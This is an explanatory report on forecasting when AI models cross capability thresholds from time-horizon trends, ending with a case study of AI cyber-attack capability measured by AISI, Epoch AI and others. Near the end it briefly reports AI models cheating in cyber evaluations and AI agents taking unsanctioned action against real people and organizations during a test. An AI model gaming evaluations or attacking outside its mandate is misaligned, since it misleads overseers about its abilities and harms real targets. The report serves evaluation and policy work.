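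A forecast for tasks that AI models must do without writing out their reasoning proved wrong even sooner. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), the median prediction from data up to April 2026 was that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, though the test was too close to saturation for a confident estimate.

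### Lopsided intervals and missing dates

Suppose an AI model's horizon is estimated at 12 hours, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. One standard deviation down is 6 hours and one up is 24, so a symmetric error in doublings becomes an error of minus 6 or plus 12 hours. A logit of 3, plus or minus 1, converts to a pass rate of 95 percent with a range from 88 to 98, so the error is skewed the other way.

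These conversions keep the draws in the same order, so the median horizon is 12 hours whether the forecaster takes the median before or after converting. The mean does depend on when it is taken, because long horizons pull up the average in hours. That average is 15.3 hours, even though half the draws are below 12.

With a fixed doubling time, converting errors in the starting level into errors in the date adds no skew, because each doubling shifts the date by the same number of months. The early end of the range for Opus 4.6 is further from the median than the late end only because METR's interval was already asymmetric, extending 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above.

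Equal errors in the slope, one too high and one too low, shift the date by different amounts because the forecaster divides by the slope. A doubling every four months is 0.25 doublings a month, so 3.8 doublings take 15 months. At 0.35 doublings a month they take 11 months, and at 0.15 they take 25. Raising the slope by 0.1 therefore makes the crossing 4 months earlier, while lowering it by 0.1 makes the crossing 10 months later.

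As the slope approaches zero, the crossing date moves later without limit, and a draw with a zero or negative slope never reaches the threshold. Such draws are most common when the series is short and noisy. In the invented series of pass rates, the last yearly gain was 0.95 logits with a standard error of 0.55. If a forecaster took the slope from that gain alone, about 4 percent of the draws would have no crossing date.

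Draws that never cross the threshold should count as later than any date, because dropping them would make the forecast too early. If 300 of 1,000 draws never cross, the median is the 500th-earliest of the 700 crossing dates, whereas dropping the 300 would give the 350th. If more than half never cross, there is no median date, and the forecaster can give only the probability of crossing by particular years. The mean is undefined if even one draw never crosses.

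A trend that levels off has the same effect. In Jonas Moss's refit of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the levelling-off curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month. A forecaster who gives that shape a 20 percent chance should have about 20 percent of draws without a date, so they can't quote a 90th percentile. METR doesn't use such a curve because there has been no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the early data can greatly change the estimated upper limit.

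### Where the draws come from

Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, resampling task families, tasks and runs as described earlier. A typical sample leaves out about 37 percent of the families and repeats others, so it resembles a different test that another team might have written.

An easier set of tasks raises every AI model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. A forecaster keeps this extra precision in the slope only by refitting all the models to the same tasks in each bootstrap sample. METR now bootstraps each model separately to get its published intervals, and treating those intervals as independent errors will overstate the uncertainty in the slope.

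Repeated runs of a task add little information because they usually agree. If any two runs had a correlation of 0.8, six runs would give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. Zhao adds that runs launched together may share an infrastructure fault, and compares runs from different batches to avoid this problem. Bootstrapping runs as though they were separate tasks would make the interval much too narrow.

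Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, resampled AI models instead of tasks. They excluded horizons above 16 hours, found a doubling time of about 129 days, and extended the trend line to thresholds from 8 to 2,000 hours. Their ranges account for which AI models were used to fit the trend, but every draw uses the same tasks, so the ranges omit what is probably the largest source of error.

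Moss used a Bayesian fit that estimates task difficulties, abilities and the trend together. Each draw from the fit is a jointly plausible set of these values, so the correlation between the trend's level and slope needs no separate treatment. With a straight-line trend, the estimated doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats the human task times as known.

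Each of Moss's intervals also takes one trend shape for granted:

| Trend in ability | Average date for one month of work | 95% interval | Average date for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |

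The straight line and the quadratic reach one month of work 10 months apart, and 125 years of work 31 months apart. Since the data don't show which shape is right, the forecaster has to assign each a probability and take that share of the draws from it. The resulting interval includes uncertainty about the shape. Readers need to see the probabilities because they are the forecaster's judgment.

### How large the errors are

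In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alex Barry measured how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. The note followed the discovery that METR's software had mistakenly been penalizing steep curves (regularization), which made every success curve slightly too shallow. Opus 4.6 passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50 percent only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty, the correction mentioned earlier, lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. In the worked example, a 20 percent cut delays the crossing by a little over a month.

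Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, often changing horizon estimates by a factor of two in either direction. When Barry removed the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, most AI models' horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Adding this 40 percent drop to METR's interval would count the same uncertainty twice, because the bootstrap already covers the chance involved in which tasks are in the suite.

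Barry also replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives. For recent AI models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent. Barry tested each curve on task families left out of the fit, and the shared slope mentioned earlier did best. This suggests that estimating separate slopes adds more noise than information.

Barry was least sure about the error in human times. About 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Random errors this large bias the top of the scale because the suite has few very long tasks. A task recorded at 20 hours is therefore more likely to be a shorter one that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated.

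To gauge the effect of noise in the human times, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With it, four success curves gave similar horizons, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. But the correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. For frontier AI models in general, Barry roughly estimates that the correction lowers the horizon by 30 percent, with anything from 0 to 60 percent possible.

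METR's method treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from one or two people or from a guess about a task that nobody finished. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. If the 14 percent applies to the width in doublings, Opus 4.6's interval becomes 4.7 to 84 hours, and the range of crossing dates in the worked example goes from 5–20 months to 4–21 months.

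Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would roughly cancel Barry's 30 percent reduction if both corrections applied in full. Making only one of them could therefore leave a forecast less accurate than making neither.

The next table converts these errors into months, using the 12-hour horizon, the 167-hour threshold and a four-month doubling time. The last row uses Moss's fit instead.

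| Source of error | Effect on the newest horizon | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, and repeated runs | 5.3 to 66 hours | 10 months earlier to 5 later |
| Human times, same error on every task | Factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months earlier or later |
| Human times, random errors | 0 to 60% lower, perhaps 30% | Up to 5 months later, perhaps 2 |
| Ceiling of 99.5% on success | About 7% lower | Less than a month later |
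| Link function | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later |
| Period used to fit the slope | None | 4 months earlier to 9 later |
| Quadratic trend instead of straight | None | 10 months earlier |

### Errors that cancel in the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. That is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent while the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

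The crossing date depends on the trend's level as well as its slope. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the slope is still right but the forecast is five months too early. This error cancels only if the threshold is too long by the same factor. That is true of a threshold of "eight times Opus 4.6's horizon", which is calculated from one of the inflated horizons, but not of a fixed threshold of 167 hours of real work.

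The faster the growth, the less a given error in the level shifts the forecast date. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take 21 months at 196 days per doubling and 13 months at four months per doubling.

Errors that affect only the newest AI models don't cancel. The regularization mistake raised the horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. In Barry's analysis, random errors in human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Suppose the newest horizon is 30 percent lower than METR estimated and the one from a year earlier is right. Growth is then about two and a half doublings a year instead of the measured three. Because the starting horizon is lower and the trend is slower, the crossing in the worked example takes 21 months instead of 15.

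ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the measured doubling time. If the people who did 12-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to typical professionals, as those who did 3.5-minute tasks, the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 8.7 doublings instead of 7.7, and the true doubling time would be about 12 percent shorter than the measured one. The public data can't be used to test for this bias, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

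The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't cancel either if the trend starts as far back as GPT-4.

### Thresholds stated in words

A policy might set its threshold at an AI model that "can reliably do a month of an engineer's work". The forecaster first has to turn each part of that phrase into a number. The delays below count from when the 50% horizon reaches 167 hours, again assuming a doubling time of four months.

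| Phrase | Stricter reading | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| "A month" | 720 clock hours instead of 167 working hours | 8 months |
| "Can do" | Succeeds 80 percent of the time | 9 months |
| "Reliably" | Even odds of passing four times in a row | 5 months |
| "An engineer's work" | A month for someone who already knows the project | 9 to 17 months |

Moss's crossing dates for one month fit a 720-hour month much better than a 167-hour one, which is partly why they are later than those in the worked example. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon for four passes in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one.

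The last row uses the earlier finding that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. Kwa and colleagues report that AI models' success on the same problems matched predictions from the contractors' times but was worse than the engineers' times would predict. A month of an insider's work therefore corresponds to 800 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale.

The crossing date also depends on which of the last section's two definitions of "80 percent of the time" is used. With a straight trend, Moss's fit puts the one-month crossing in February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty and in October 2030 for the average over all tasks of that length. The fit probably exaggerates this 20-month gap. The first two rows of the table together delay the crossing by 17 months, and using the lower end of the last row brings the total delay to 26 months. That delay is longer than the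 full width of the 95% interval from random draws, and more data would not reduce it.

### Thresholds near the ceiling

A pass rate looks more precise than a phrase, but it makes a poor threshold if it lies close to the highest score anyone could reach. Suppose the best AI model scores 90 percent on a test, the threshold is 95 percent, and the ceiling-adjusted logit rises by one unit a year:

| Ceiling | Time to reach 95 percent |
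|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months |
| 97% | 16 months |
| 96% | 22 months |
| 95% or lower | Never |

In the earlier example, an audit found six broken tasks in a sample of 200, which put the ceiling between 93.6 and 98.6 percent. If the forecaster draws ceilings from that range, roughly one draw in ten falls below 95 percent and has no crossing date. In those draws, broken tasks keep the score below 95 percent however capable AI becomes. A policy triggered by that score might never take effect, even if the ability it was meant to track kept growing.

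A 99% time horizon has the same weakness, for the reasons given earlier. The 80% horizon is safer, but METR calculates it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a crossing date for one adds little information to a crossing date for the other.

A better threshold would be a middling score on harder tasks. Instead of 95 percent on a nearly saturated test, a policy could use 50 percent on a fixed, audited set of tasks that current AI models mostly fail. The policy should also specify who supplies the human times, how many attempts the AI model gets and which tools it can use. If the trend rises one logit a year, lowering the ceiling from 100 to 97 percent would move the date it crosses 50 percent by only about three weeks.

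## A full case: trends in AI cyber-attack capability

Several groups have measured AI models' hacking ability, each on a different scale. In April 2026 two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored far above the existing trend lines on these tests. The longest record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models for this ability since 2023.

### Two kinds of test

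AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained challenges in which an AI model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the full suite at 96 tasks, of which AISI uses 70 for comparisons over time. It sorts them by how much experience a person would need:

| Level | Experience in cybersecurity | Tasks among the 70 |
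|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

These levels give only an order, so AISI also assigns each task a human time.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the AI model has to carry out a whole attack from an initial foothold. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so that partial progress counts. AISI had only two ranges when it calculated its trends, so it based them on the narrow tasks alone.

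### From eight months to less than five

AISI published its first trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It used METR's method, with experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans, to calculate the 50% time horizon on cyber tasks. The horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI called this doubling time an upper bound. The true figure could be shorter partly because AISI tested updated versions of some older models but dated them by their original release, which makes the early models look too strong and growth look too slow.

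The summary of the findings says that "performance" in some areas doubles every eight months. Here "performance" means the time humans take to complete the tasks, and doubling that time doesn't necessarily mean doubling the ability.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a figure AISI had reached internally in February. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, so the implied growth rose from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. Using the 80% horizon doesn't explain the change, because the November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%. Part of the revision may come from starting the trend line in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, instead of early 2023.

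The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one AI model was left out. That range is not a confidence interval, because every version of the fit uses the same tasks and human times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trend lines. AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. As of late October 2026, it had not published a newer doubling time.

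### Independent studies

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five public benchmarks, with tasks estimated to take experts from half a second to 25 hours. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed single-shot runs among the study's limitations. In April 2026, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

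| Study | Horizon | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | 50% | Since early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, May 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About five years | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The studies show fairly similar recent trends but different levels. In mid-2025 the best 50% horizon was six minutes in Peters's study and over an hour in AISI's. That is a gap of at least 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at Peters's rate. A forecaster who took the level from one study and the trend from another could easily be wrong by more than a year.

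Lyptus estimated the best 50% horizon at about three hours when AI models could use two million tokens per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The longest tasks the summary lists take less than seven hours, so 10.5 hours is an extrapolation. Rerunning only the failures also gives the model a second attempt at those tasks, which would raise its success rate from 50% to 75% on a task it passes half the time, even with the same token limit.

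### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capability index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new exploitation tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as well as AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on financial software. It scored close to the maximum on two older tests, Cybench and CyberGym.

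Epoch AI had to estimate some of the ceilings. ExploitGym's creators thought that only 60 to 70 percent of its weaknesses could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65 percent. It found that any value of 50 percent or more gave similar results. It set CyberGym's ceiling at 95 percent but suspected this was still too high.

The seven-month lead depends on the scale. It is the extra time the earlier trend would have needed to reach Mythos Preview's score, which Epoch AI estimated by extending a straight line beyond the earlier AI models. If the earlier trend curves upwards on another scale, the lead there is shorter. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, seven months would correspond to tasks 2.8 times as long, and the interval to tasks between 1.6 and 6.8 times as long. The index includes AISI's own tests, so it doesn't independently confirm AISI's results.

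Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it used a raw count instead. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier AI models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear, though the model seemed to produce fewer false alarms and judge severity better.

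Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of the model. Barry notes that AISI's first results, METR's time horizon and a Microsoft test of defensive skills all came from an early checkpoint, a version saved before the April release. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the second range, Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The difference on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally able versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result and Epoch AI's index make a real improvement more likely. A forecaster should plot the two versions as separate points.

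### Too few long tasks

AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

Six tasks are too few to establish even the 80% horizon securely. An AI model with an 80% chance of passing each task would pass all six 26% of the time. Taken alone, six passes out of six support a pass rate of at least 61% on similar tasks, with 95% confidence. Results on the shorter tasks add information only given an assumed shape for the success curve.

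The human times are also least reliable here, because AISI has only a few timed attempts on these six tasks. Barry recalls hearing that, for some of METR's tasks, only about 60 percent of expert estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If experts overestimated 12-hour tasks by a factor of two but got one-hour tasks right, an estimated doubling time of 4.7 months over that range should be 6.5 months.

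Another possible distortion is cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The token limit changes the trend

AISI limits each attempt in its main trend to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the frontier 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend among AI models from the past year about 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Fourteen hours is again longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May.

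The tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for it, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and lowers the highest achievable pass rate as tasks get longer. The limit also makes results depend on token efficiency as well as ability. An AI model that learns to do the same work with half the tokens can finish tasks about twice as long under the same limit, even if it can't do anything harder than before.

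The effect on a threshold date is large. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at an 80% horizon of 40 hours. If the frontier started at 2 hours and doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach the threshold in 20 months, compared with 4.5 months if it started at 14 hours on a trend 60 percent steeper.

A harm-based threshold should use a budget that an attacker could afford. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and AI models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns that a pass rate of 5 percent at two million tokens might become 30 percent at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. Better software around the model has a similar effect. In an AISI experiment, an improved set-up reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens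 the original needed.

### Undefended networks

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the AI model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A longer time horizon on the same tasks wouldn't settle this, because avoiding detection may be a separate skill. Speed and persistence could help an attacker on an undefended network but expose it on a monitored one. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and live responses, and results on them will need a separate trend. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out whatever help AI gives defenders.

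Real incidents are relevant but hard to place on an ability scale. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The incident shows that AI models can act against targets outside the laboratory, but it doesn't provide a success rate against defended networks.

### What a policymaker could have concluded

In December 2025 a policymaker could have read that the pass rate on apprentice tasks had risen from under 9 percent to 50 percent in two years. A straight line through either the pass rates or their logits reaches 90 percent in late 2027. The time horizon was one hour in mid-2025. With a doubling time of eight months, it would have reached about 2.4 hours by April 2026, and even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have reached only 4.4 hours.

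All of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. By spring 2026 Mythos Preview was passing every task of eight hours or more within the old token limit, and an early version had passed 73 percent of expert tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Changing the scale wouldn't have prevented the error, because the trend sped up.

In hindsight, the raw results were the clearest warning. No AI model had completed an expert task before April 2025, and a year later one completed most of them. But pass rates on the easier tasks can now only flatten, which gives the false impression that progress has stopped. The time horizon avoids this problem, but its estimate has almost no upper limit. Epoch AI's index could still distinguish between the newest AI models because it included harder tests.

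| Statement | Do these results support it? |
|---|---|
| AI models can take over a small, undefended simulated network from a foothold | Yes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did |
| Leading AI models have not reached a 40-hour horizon | No. The longest narrow task takes 12 hours |
| AI will reach a 40-hour horizon by a particular date | Only if the forecaster states the token limit and assumes a trend |
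| AI models can break into well-defended networks | Not tested |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the closed frontier after 4 to 7 months | Yes, for the two that AISI tested by July 2026 |

The last statement doesn't depend on distances along any ability scale. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, and about as well on the ranges as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. A government can use that lag to estimate how long defenders have before similar abilities become available without safeguards, but it can't assume the lag will stay the same after a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

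Whole attack scenarios are more useful than the narrow tasks for setting a threshold that AI models haven't yet passed. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the security company Irregular, proposes a way to score the difficulty of these scenarios without relying on human time alone. Epoch AI lists pass rates on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own set of scenarios, of 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. In June 2026, a threshold of 50 percent on CyScenarioBench would have been above all three scores and well below saturation. To keep that threshold meaningful, a policy would also have to set a fixed token limit, audit the scenarios and add defenders.
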